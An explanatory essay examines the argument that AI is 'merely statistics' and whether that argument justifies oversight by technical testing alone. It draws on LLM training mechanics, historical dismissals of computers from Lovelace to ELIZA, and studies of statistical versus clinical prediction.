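# The claim that AI is merely statistics, and its effect on debates about AI safety

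## What the claim says and what would follow from it

"It's only statistics" is a common reply to worries about artificial intelligence (AI). The full argument starts from how engineers build AI systems and concludes that society should oversee them by testing whether they work, leaving ethics and law out of it. People usually state only part of this argument. In the summer of 2024, for example, a University College London survey asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. One answered that people fail to recognise that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, classified this answer as a concern about public misunderstanding of AI. Another respondent answered, "Nothing, it's just a software."

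The two answers sound alike but lead to different conclusions. The researcher who called AI a set of statistical methods worried about people who take it for more than that, while the one who called it software saw nothing to worry about. It takes several steps to get from a description of the technology to the conclusion that there is nothing to worry about, and they are easier to see once it is clear what "statistical" means here.

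### What is statistical about these systems

A statistical model is a formula that relates some quantities to others and allows for chance. Suppose a bank wants to use a loan applicant's income and existing debts to estimate how likely they are to default. A common formula, logistic regression, multiplies each item by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. An analyst uses the records of past loans to find the weights that make the actual repayments and defaults as probable as possible.

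Machine learning is the same kind of operation, often with a much larger formula. Engineers fit a model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A neural network chains many weighted sums in layers. Fokoué (2025), in *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, points out that logistic regression has exactly the structure of a one-layer neural network, and that engineers train deep networks for classification with the same error measure that statisticians derived for logistic regression. The blog post *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019) also counts neural networks as a special case of statistical models. It adds that, in practice, people cannot explore every set of parameter values that the data would allow for a network, so they fit it by approximate methods and judge it by how well it predicts.

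Some AI is not fitted to data. An expert system applies rules that programmers write from the knowledge of human specialists, such as "refuse the loan if the applicant missed two payments last year". Joyce's *Big Data, AI and Psychiatry* describes expert systems as the engineering side of symbolic AI in the 1980s, used for tasks such as decision support in medicine, and contrasts symbolic reasoning with the statistical methods of neural networks. So "AI is statistics" is a claim about machine learning, which now dominates the field, and was never true of everything called AI.

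A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a very large neural network for text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next word. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model the book mentions, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, which its developers fitted to more than 15 trillion tokens.

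In a simplified example, the text so far is "The bank approved the", and the network has computed a score for each of three candidate words. The program raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive. It then divides each result by their total, 11.11, so that the final values add up to 1. This procedure is called softmax.

| Next word | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
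|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| merger | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| plan | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

To pick a word, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 yields "loan", one from 0.665 to 0.910 yields "merger", and a higher one yields "plan". If the draw is 0.72, the text becomes "The bank approved the merger", and the network computes new scores for the next word. A real vocabulary holds roughly 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). The same paper explains why the model has to use all the preceding text. In a story set in a bar, a model that used only the last few words would no longer have the setting as input, and might continue an order with a three-course menu.

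Suppose the sentence appears in the training text and continues with "loan". The model gave that word a probability of 0.665, which is 0.335 short of 1. Training adjusts the parameters slightly so that the score for "loan" goes up in proportion to that shortfall, while the scores for "merger" and "plan" go down in proportion to the probability the model gave each of them. If the scores moved by exactly those amounts, the probability of "loan" would rise to about 0.77. Engineers repeat this across trillions of tokens, and the model learns a good deal besides which words follow which. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The square root of 4 is", where a good prediction takes some arithmetic, and "The professor said that he", from which a model may come to link professors with men.

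Developers then train the model further. Jurafsky and Martin list three parts of this post-training. In instruction tuning, engineers continue fitting the model on hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and other instructions. In preference alignment, people compare pairs of answers. Su (2025) notes in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* that a widely used version relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a score and turns two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. The formula is the softmax above with two rows instead of three. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model produces attempts at a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely, so no human-written text has to supply the next word.

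"It predicts the next word" accurately describes the finished model's output, which is still a probability for each token, but it leaves out part of the training. After post-training, the model's parameters reflect what people preferred and which attempts succeeded, as well as what people wrote. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, says that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

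Su also distinguishes a wide sense of "statistics", which covers any method that uses data to predict, from a narrow sense, which covers methods with parameters that a person can interpret and with explicit statements of uncertainty. The bank's analyst can read the weight on income off the regression, but nobody can read 405 billion parameters that way, and Su expects LLMs to remain black boxes for the foreseeable future. Someone who hears "it's just statistics" may picture the regression and wrongly assume that a specialist somewhere knows why an LLM gives the answers it gives.

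### Four claims and the steps between them

The phrase "merely statistics" can carry any of four claims. The method claim is that engineers build AI systems with statistical methods. The capability claim is that, because they are statistical, AI systems cannot understand, reason or discover anything new. According to the agency claim, their being statistical means that they have no goals and cannot act against their users' wishes. The oversight claim is about what people should do: because AI systems are statistical, they need technical evaluation only, and no ethical or legal scrutiny. Written out in full, the argument that joins them looks like this:

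1. AI systems are statistical: engineers build them with statistical methods. (The method claim.)
2. No statistical system can understand, reason or discover anything new.
3. So AI systems cannot understand, reason or discover anything new. (The capability claim.)
4. No statistical system has goals or can act against its users' wishes.
5. So AI systems have no goals and cannot act against their users' wishes. (The agency claim.)
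6. A system that cannot understand and has no goals needs technical evaluation only.
7. So AI systems need technical evaluation only. (The oversight claim.)

Lines 2, 4 and 6 are the extra premises, which speakers tend to leave out. Without them, the method claim implies only that AI systems are statistical.

The premise that no statistical system can understand or reason covers every model of every size, including those that nobody has built yet, so a list of mistakes by present systems cannot establish it. Establishing it requires a reason why fitting parameters to data rules out understanding. If the only reason offered is that the system's workings have a simple description, the argument is an instance of what philosophers call the redescription fallacy. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026), a policy paper from the British professional body, says that AI systems recognise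 patterns and use them to predict the best response, and concludes that this is "fundamentally different to how humans think". That may well be true, but concluding that AI systems do not think requires the further premise that only the human way of thinking counts.

Whether the premise about goals is true depends on what a goal is. If a goal is something a being consciously holds, many people will grant that a statistical model has none. But the second half of the agency claim then needs its own argument, because a system could frustrate its users without any conscious purpose. If a goal is a result that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, a thermostat has one, and the premise needs an argument about what training makes a model steer towards. On either definition, having goals is a separate matter from understanding, and a person can accept the capability claim and reject the agency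 claim.

Line 6, on what kind of oversight a system without understanding or goals needs, is the only line that is a judgement about what ethics and law are for. No fact about how engineers build a system can establish it. Bridges and medicines have no goals either, yet their makers have legal duties, so anyone who defends line 6 also has to explain how an AI system differs from them.

Some speakers draw a conclusion about law from the method claim without mentioning minds or goals. Bianca Wylie, who works on digital governance, told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AI is something as generic as "advanced computational statistics". The committee was considering a bill that included a general statute on AI, which Wylie wanted removed. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a site that publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, a speaker argued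 against general regulation of AI on related grounds: "We didn't regulate mathematics. We didn't regulate statistics." The speaker added that the software industry had not done badly without general regulation. Both arguments rely on the further premise that a general-purpose method should not have a law of its own. Wylie's conclusion is narrower than the oversight claim, since it leaves plenty of legal scrutiny in place. She told the committee that harm always depends on context, and wanted the ministers already responsible for cars, forestry or the environment to deal with AI in their own sectors.

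In *Is AI guilty of pre-crime?*, Williamson similarly holds that AI is not an obvious category for a distinct regulatory or ethical approach, while general frameworks such as competition law apply to it as they do to everything else. The oversight claim is "no ethical or legal scrutiny of AI", which is easy to confuse with "no special rules for AI".

### One loan score and the questions people can ask of it

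The bank's loan model shows what the oversight claim would keep and what it would drop. Technical evaluation measures how well a system performs a defined task. Evaluators would measure how often the model is wrong on past loans that the analyst didn't use to fit it, and check whether about one in ten applicants with a predicted default risk of 10 percent actually default. They would also compare error rates between groups of applicants. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026), which looks at AI in financial advice, also suggests checking whether a small change in the input flips the recommendation and whether the test data resemble the real customers. Because economic conditions and customers change, the society wants the measuring to continue after launch.

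Ethical scrutiny concerns whether anyone should build or use the system, for what purpose, and who bears the consequences of its errors. Good measurements do not settle these questions. Suppose a bank loses £10,000 on a default and earns £1,000 on a repaid loan. Lending is then profitable only if the risk of default is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The bank turns away applicants with a risk of 12 percent, although 88 out of 100 of them would have repaid. Its calculation leaves out what refusal costs those 88. If that cost is counted at £1,000 each, the cut-off rises to 1 in 6, about 17 percent, and the same applicants get loans. (A fuller calculation would also count what a default does to the borrower.) The model and its probabilities are identical in both cases, so testing their accuracy cannot show which cut-off is right. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) make the general point in *Statistics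 in the Age of AI* that greater computing power cannot by itself determine which consequences matter or assign responsibility for a decision.

Legal scrutiny holds the makers or users of a system to legal duties, such as those on discrimination, safety or liability. A lawyer would ask whether the bank's refusals unlawfully discriminate against one group, whether the bank owes the applicant an explanation, and who is liable if the score is wrong. The Royal Statistical Society observes that liability is not obvious when one organisation develops a system, another buys it and a third party relies on the output.

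The three kinds of inquiry share evidence but use it differently. A comparison of error rates between groups is a measurement that both the ethicist and the lawyer will want. *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (Friedrich, Antes and colleagues, 2020) cites a German police trial of facial recognition at a Berlin railway station, where the system wrongly flagged 0.67 percent of passers-by in one test phase and 0.34 percent in another. Neither percentage determines whether the police should scan everyone at a station to find a few offenders. Friedrich and colleagues add that even a socially accepted use with justifiable error rates can raise serious ethical questions, particularly if it discriminates against a minority.

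### The same starting point, used to ask for more scrutiny

People who want more oversight also make the method claim. The Royal Statistical Society begins *AI is Statistics* by saying that "LLMs are complex statistical models", then asks for more checking. It reasons that the output of a probabilistic system varies with chance, with the data and with the group of people concerned, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. Its example is live facial recognition, where performance claims sometimes come without confidence intervals or results for different groups. The society wants regulators to adopt a common framework that requires this information. Its paper on regulation goes further and asks that regulators have the power to make firms produce evidence about high-risk systems. Most of that evidence would be technical evaluation, but firms would have a legal duty to produce it, which the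 oversight claim would rule out.

Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, goes beyond the method claim but still rejects the oversight claim. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes an LLM as modelling the distribution of word forms in text, and suggests that people who credit it with reasoning misread what it does. In the same article, she objects to the exploitation of data workers and to systems that supposedly detect criminality from a photograph of a face. In her view, selling a machine for such purposes is wrong partly because it lacks understanding.

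Another reason for statisticians to call AI statistics is to assert their field's place in it. Fokoué calls his paper a "reclamation project" and describes statistics as the brain of AI and computer science as the brawn. Friedrich and colleagues say more cautiously that statistics might be considered a core element of AI, and note that statisticians developed important methods such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. In AIhub's *RWDS Big Questions* (2026), a panel of statisticians discussed how to explain their work to outsiders. The article attributes AI's successful marketing to talk of transformation and possibility, and says that statistics can be presented in those terms too. Recognition tends to bring funding, and the Royal Statistical Society asks government and funding bodies to pay for research in which its members would take part.

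This interest is a reason to be careful with the strongest wording of the method claim, though it does not make the claim false. *AI is Statistics* acknowledges in a footnote that AI also draws heavily on linear algebra, calculus, numerical optimisation and computer science. Statisticians are also still working out how to apply their methods to the new systems. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) sees a large gap between how researchers formulate problems about LLMs and the design of statistical procedures that fit how developers build them. Su, who argues that LLMs need more statistics, expects that work to form a "mosaic" of specialised topics rather than a single theory.

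## Early computers: "it only does what it is told", 1843 to 1976

People dismissed computers as mere arithmetic before they dismissed them as statistics. They argued that a machine carries out a person's orders, so any intelligence in the results belongs to the person. They pointed to the machine's obedience as people now point to its being "merely statistical". Obedience seemed to show that a machine could not originate anything or turn against whoever gave the orders.

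### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, but never completed it. Punched cards, like those that controlled looms for weaving patterns, would have set the operations and their order. Ada Lovelace wrote in her 1843 commentary on the design, *Notes by the Translator*, that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

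People who quote these lines tend to omit their context. Lovelace was warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine, which she expected people to overrate at first and then, in reaction, to undervalue. Elsewhere in the notes she denied that it belonged with "mere calculating machines". She wrote that its operations could apply to things other than numbers, and that it might compose elaborate pieces of music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form.

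She also saw that the person giving the orders need not know the answer, only the series of operations that produces it. Astronomers had published rival calculations of about 295 coefficients that describe disturbances in the moon's motion, and only 101 agreed exactly. Lovelace expected the engine to remove the calculation errors behind many such disagreements. Her remark therefore limits the engine to procedures that people can specify, which is a much weaker limit than restricting it to results they already know. She granted, too, that the cards "may give it wrong orders", so even a perfectly obedient machine can produce something its user did not want.

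Alan Turing discussed the remark as "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could learn, but that this did not show such machines were impossible. He also argued that, with enough storage and speed, the Analytical Engine could have imitated any other machine that works in separate steps. So if any such machine can think for itself, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine could have done so too.

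Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he replied, and blamed his own hasty calculations. He also argued that people can accept a fact without seeing all its consequences. A puzzle from elsewhere in the paper illustrates this. Someone wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, and orders the machine to try 51, 52 and so on. The machine stops at 81, since 8 plus 1 is 9 and 9 squared is 81. The person specified every step without knowing where the search would end.

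Turing did not expect this to silence critics, who could say that the surprise came from the human observer and reflected no credit on the machine. His discussion of learning machines goes further, because the person no longer specifies every step. He proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make the events before it more likely to recur. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Given such a machine, Turing thought it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

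In 1950 this was mostly a proposal. Turing had taught one such machine "a few things", but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox to count the experiment as a success. He also admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had shown that Lovelace's remark does not prove a limit on all machines, but it was still unclear whether anyone could build a machine that learned much.

### The "obedient slave argument"

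The public had meanwhile been reading about electronic brains. Edmund Berkeley, a computer consultant, published *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* in 1949. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) recounts that *Time* asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman, and that *Collier's* asked a few years later whether a mechanical brain could replace its readers. The historians Haigh, Priestley and Rope, quoted in *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors and the Incredible Hype* (2018), found that many computing pioneers themselves thought of computers as artificial brains.

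Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the reaction in "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", an essay from the early 1960s. He admitted that computer builders had "hastened to proclaim" that their machines did not think. He named the usual reasoning the "obedient slave argument", which holds that a computer does only what its programmer tells it, so it cannot be intelligent. Armer argued against it, partly out of a practical concern: he thought such attitudes inhibited research into machine intelligence. He wanted sceptics to tolerate the research even if they remained unconvinced. Because he supported the field, his admission about the builders is more credible than his view of how much these attitudes harmed research.

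Arthur Samuel's checkers program illustrates the dispute over whether a computer only does what it is told. Samuel, a consultant to IBM's director of research, had given a computer a model of the board and instructions for looking ahead. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune*, describes two further routines, one that stored past positions and how they had turned out, and another that improved the way the program appraised a position. Samuel had told the program how to learn, and it came to beat him consistently with moves he could not have told it to make.

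Samuel did not think this refuted the argument. He said the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique unknown to people. He expected machines to modify their own rules, and even their methods of modifying them, but insisted that none would do so until someone had shown it how to proceed. He scoffed at the idea that a machine would acquire a will of its own. But "shown how to proceed" now covers everything from a list of moves to a method for rewriting methods. If the phrase is read that broadly, the statement is true of every program, and nobody can use it to predict what a program will be able to do or whether its behaviour will suit the user.

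Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other pioneers of AI, argued that people are programmed too, by their genes at birth and then by experience, so a person is no less determined than a computer. Together with J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs for theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's treatise on logic, and at least one proof was shorter than the original. Their argument implies that if following a program rules out originality, it rules it out for people too. A critic who rejects the comparison has to say which difference between the two kinds of programming matters, and "it only does what it is told" does not identify one.

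Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. He thought such a machine highly unlikely because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. Burck supported this with other people's estimate that copying the brain would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. But the article's own figures, 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, give a total of about $10.5 billion.

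### What IBM did, and a story about its salesmen

IBM had helped to start the field. Nathaniel Rochester, chief designer of its 701 computer, was one of the four people who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, from which AI took its name. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the company then became less interested, and an internal report of about 1960 "took a strong position against broad support for AI". Work on checkers and chess continued. The council gives no source for the report and does not explain the report's reasoning, so it is weak evidence for any particular motive. IBM may have feared for its image or judged the research a poor investment.

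Rozek (2014) tells a popular story about IBM's motive in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, a column for a trade publication. In this story, news from Dartmouth frightened IBM's customers and orders for the 701 dried up, so IBM suspended its AI research and sent out its sales force with the message that "computers can only do what we program them to do".

The dates in Rozek's column do not fit. IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders in 1953 that the company had hoped for five orders for the 701 and received eighteen. *The machine that built IBM* (2026) counts only nineteen built. Almost all the demand therefore came three years before the workshop that supposedly ended it. Rozek also says the participants announced that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years, but Simon published that forecast in 1965. The column cites no document or witness for the instruction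 to the sales force. IBM also did not turn away from AI as soon as the workshop ended. The National Research Council records that the company welcomed John McCarthy, another of the workshop's organisers, to its laboratories afterwards.

There is better evidence for a more modest version. Ensmenger describes IBM's efforts, beginning in the early 1950s, to reassure the public that computers were not about to take over human affairs. The company helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy in which reference librarians fear that a computer will replace them. The computer turns out to be unintelligent, and it malfunctions when a technician asks about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu and has to be fixed with a hairpin. IBM's campaign thus began before Dartmouth, and the fear it addressed in the film was about jobs. Together with Armer's admission and Samuel's statements in *Fortune*,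 the campaign makes it quite plausible that salesmen used the line, but the claim that IBM ordered them to because of AI research remains unsupported.

### Explaining a program and explaining it away

In *ELIZA*, a 1966 paper on his conversation program of that name, Joseph Weizenbaum observed that people lose their admiration for a program once they learn how it works. Its "magic crumbles away", he wrote, and they see it as "a mere collection of procedures". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to regard the program as a curiosity rather than as "intelligent". Weizenbaum wanted readers to reassess ELIZA in this way.

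The program, in its best-known version, replied roughly as a psychotherapist might. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the highest-ranking one. Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". One rule looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It cuts the sentence into four pieces:

1. It seems that
2. you
3. hate
4. me

The program discards the first piece, turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", and puts "What makes you think" in front, so the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". With "envy" in place of "hate", the same steps would produce "What makes you think I envy you". The program never uses the meaning of the third piece. If it finds no keyword, it makes a remark that would fit almost anything, or returns to something the user typed earlier.

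Here the deflating explanation succeeds, because it covers the whole procedure and nothing in the procedure depends on what "hate" means. That finding justifies the word "mere". It would not be enough to show that the program consists of comprehensible steps, since a program that proves theorems does too. Turing had already observed that describing the method a machine could use for some task does little to impress doubters, who think that the method, "whatever it may be, for it must be mechanical", is "really rather base". A person who reasons like this has decided the matter before hearing the explanation, and commits the redescription fallacy.

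People often stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. This response, which Weizenbaum described, recurred over decades and became known as the AI effect. Chess is the standard example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An essayist in the Washington Examiner wrote that computers playing chess do not think: "They simply calculate." The essayist also reported that grandmasters watching the second game would have taken Deep Blue for a great human player if they had not known it was a machine.

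People can have good reason to change their minds about whether a task requires intelligence. They may have believed that chess required general intelligence and then learned from chess programs that fast search was enough. Samuel had said in 1964 that a future championship program would win through the same memory and speed as his checkers program, so he at least was not inventing an excuse afterwards. The AI effect becomes a fault in reasoning when a critic offers a task as the test of intelligence and withdraws it only because a machine has passed. If the critic does this every time, no achievement could count as evidence against their view.

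One critic in Armer's essay did name a test in advance, and would accept that a machine could think only after it had proved Fermat's last theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for three centuries, and succeeded only in the 1990s. Every human being in Armer's day would also have failed the test, so failing it could hardly show an absence of thought. But the standard was at least definite, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove.

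### When a lack of understanding is a reason for caution

Some critics in the 1960s argued that computers were to be feared because they do not really think, the same premise that others used to argue that there was nothing to fear. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told *Fortune* that if machines really thought as men do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. Computer intelligence, he said, has no emotional basis and works only on the problem it has been set. This does no harm in technical work, where success is easy to define. But in social, military or moral decisions people weigh many things at once, and a computer can handle only the situations that its programmer anticipated.

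David Johnson and Arthur Kobler made a related case in *Science*. Their example was a program that plots the route of a new highway from physical factors, without accounting for how ugly the result will be. They worried that the neat, decisive look of the output would tempt people to skip the value judgement and, in effect, leave responsibility to the computer. Burck thought their case was one-sided and based on supposition. He argued that a company that let a machine replace its judgement would lose to smarter competitors. His reply is reasonable for businesses with competitors, but it doesn't apply to armies or courts, which don't lose customers when they decide badly.

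Weizenbaum developed the argument at book length in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The response to ELIZA had disturbed him. Explaining the program had evidently not dispelled the illusion that it understood people, at least not for everyone. His secretary, who had watched him build it and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists believed such programs could develop into automatic therapy.

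Weizenbaum concluded that, since nobody knows how to make computers wise, people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. He allowed that a computer might make legal or psychiatric decisions, and that some of them might even be correct, but it would reach them on grounds that no human being should accept. This reasoning contradicts the last step of the oversight claim. He agreed that the program understands nothing, and for that reason held that measuring its accuracy could not settle whether to use it.

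If a program without understanding made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced, following Weizenbaum's position and refusing to use it would harm the people it would have judged correctly. His answer works only where the reasons for a decision matter as well as its outcome. It is easy to accept that they matter for a prison sentence, where the defendant is owed an explanation, but much harder for a weather forecast.

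## Prediction formulas and expert systems in medicine, credit and insurance, 1954 to 1990

By the time Weizenbaum's book appeared, psychologists had spent two decades studying procedures that, without any understanding, made fewer mistakes than specialists. Many were formulas short enough to work out by hand, and nobody doubted that they were statistics. Applicants and professionals still objected to them on ethical grounds, and lawmakers and judges limited what even an accurate formula could justify.

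### Meehl's comparison of formulas with clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, a specialist forms a judgement from test scores and other facts. In statistical prediction, a formula combines them. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes the two most important rules for comparing these methods. The specialist and the formula had to work from the same data, and researchers had to make sure that the formula's success did not come from chance patterns in the sample they had fitted it to, usually by testing it on new cases.

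Meehl wrote in 1986 that, of about 90 studies comparing formulas with clinicians, hardly half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in the clinicians' favour. By 1993 the number of studies was closer to 140. Meehl and his co-authors had a stake in this tally, but the studies were done by many researchers in many fields.

In one study, pathologists scored nine features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings hardly predicted how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine scores did, though modestly. In another study, 43 loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74 percent of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities classified 80 percent correctly.

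Most of the exceptions came from medicine. In one of them, a doctor in intensive care predicted better than a scoring system, but the doctor had also examined the patients. Dawes and colleagues reply that researchers could add whatever the doctor noticed to the formula, which might then predict better than the doctor. This reply is fair if the question is which method combines information better. But a hospital has to choose between its existing formula and its doctors, who can notice things that nobody thought to put in the formula.

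Although none of these formulas understood cancer or bankruptcy, they did part of the experts' work better than the experts did. A system's lack of understanding is therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

### Dawes and the complaint about "mere numbers"

Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even crude formulas beat experts. A linear model is a weighted sum, like the loan score before the bank converts it into a probability. Analysts usually fit the weights to data. In what Dawes called an improper model, they choose the weights some other way, such as by making them all equal.

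Dawes asked how to compare two applicants to graduate school, one with 750 on the entrance exam and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Both measures can be put on a common scale by dividing each by the amount applicants typically differ, say 70 points on the exam and 0.2 on grades. The first applicant then leads by one unit on the exam and trails by two on grades, so the second ranks higher if the measures have equal weight. The order reverses only if the exam counts more than twice as much as grades. Moderate changes in the weights often don't change a ranking, so rough weights can do nearly as well as the best ones.

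The table gives some of the results Dawes reported. Each number is a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect relation.

| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
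| Later faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones because weights fitted to a small sample reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes advised having at least 15 or 20 cases for each item in the formula before trusting fitted weights. The figure for human judgment in the last row comes from an admissions committee and covers only 23 students, so it is less certain than the others.

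Dawes sorted the objections into technical, psychological and ethical ones. One technical objection was that correlations ignore how much harm different errors do, since calling a psychotic patient neurotic may do more harm than the reverse. He replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set of candidates, which requires only a good ranking, and that his critics had never specified a weighting of errors under which the clinicians would do better. This defends the formula as a predictor, but a hospital must still decide how high a score has to be before it treats someone as psychotic. Like the bank's cut-off, that threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so the objection Dawes classed as technical also contains an ethical question.

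Other critics suspected that researchers had tested the wrong experts. Of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychosis from neurosis, 5 did better than a formula with equal weights, and none did better than the formula with fitted weights. Dawes pointed out that critics had already had 25 years to produce better judges.

Dawes offered psychological explanations for why people trust their own judgement anyway. They remember striking cases that a formula would have got wrong. They also make some of their predictions come true. For example, a waiter who expects a poor tip may neglect the table and then get a poor tip. When a dean learned that a formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's, the dean answered, "Twice nothing is nothing." Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounted for 16 percent of the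 variation in ratings and the committee for 4 percent. Dawes thought the dean was assuming that somebody could predict the other 84 percent.

The ethical objection was that formulas dehumanise people. At a fair, Dawes overheard a woman call it "horribly unfair" that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. She objected to the use of numbers as a reason for more scrutiny, whereas in the oversight claim the same point is a reason for less. Dawes answered that grades record more than three years of work, and that there was no evidence that a half-hour interview led to better choices. Making an exception for an applicant with a low score also takes a place from someone with a higher score, who might have shown equally impressive talent if anyone had looked for it. Dawes called refusing to use the better method "cheating the people we serve".

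The Oregon psychology department later told prospective applicants what formula it used and what their chances of admission were at different scores. A committee that worked by intuition could hardly do this. Some people still complained that the formula was dehumanising.

Dawes defended formulas on ethical grounds and did not claim that they were exempt from ethics. His defence is a strong argument against interviews that add nothing, but it assumes that later faculty ratings are the right thing to predict. If the faculty underrate some group of students, a formula that predicts the ratings more accurately will also reproduce that bias more accurately, and checking the formula against the ratings would not reveal it.

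### The Denver police bullet

Dawes used a dispute over police ammunition to show how to separate technical from ethical judgement. In 1974 Denver's police chief recommended replacing the standard round-nosed bullet with a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The police wanted a bullet that would more reliably prevent a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries and amounted to outlawed "dum-dum" bullets. Both sides called in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets, which left politicians debating ballistics and the experts debating social policy.

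Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, split the dispute into two questions. They asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet and arrived at three criteria: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three, while the policymakers had to decide how much each criterion mattered. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones.

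The top-ranked bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

Some invented ratings show why the method could settle such a bitter dispute. Each bullet has two scores from 0 to 100, one for stopping effectiveness and one for safety, meaning how well it avoids injury and harm to bystanders. The last three columns give the weighted averages.

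| Bullet | Stopping | Safety | Equal weights | Stopping counts double | Safety counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 50 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| A | 80 | 40 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| C | 45 | 80 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 68.3 |

Bullet B is better than the old one in both respects. If only those two respects matter, nobody has a reason to keep the old bullet, whichever weights they prefer. A ballistics expert can establish this but cannot choose between A, B and C, since each of them wins under one set of weights. Dawes notes that eight of the bullets in Denver were in this position. Any other bullet that was better than one of the eight in one respect was worse than it in the other, so any weighting would have selected one of the eight.

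Few cases better show the value of separating technical from ethical judgement. The experts could report facts without taking sides, and the policymakers could say what they cared about without claiming to know ballistics. But the method needed both contributions, so it doesn't support the oversight claim, which would keep the experts' ratings and drop the policymakers' judgement about what a bullet ought to do.

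The separation was also less complete than it looks. Equal weighting is itself a value judgement, and in Denver the analysts suggested it. The weights were unequal in effect, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders almost coincided. Both depend on how far a bullet penetrates, so counting them separately gave penetration about two-thirds of the total weight, as in the table's last column. An official who thought that stopping an attacker mattered as much as avoiding injury would have needed different weights, and in the invented example would have chosen B instead of C.

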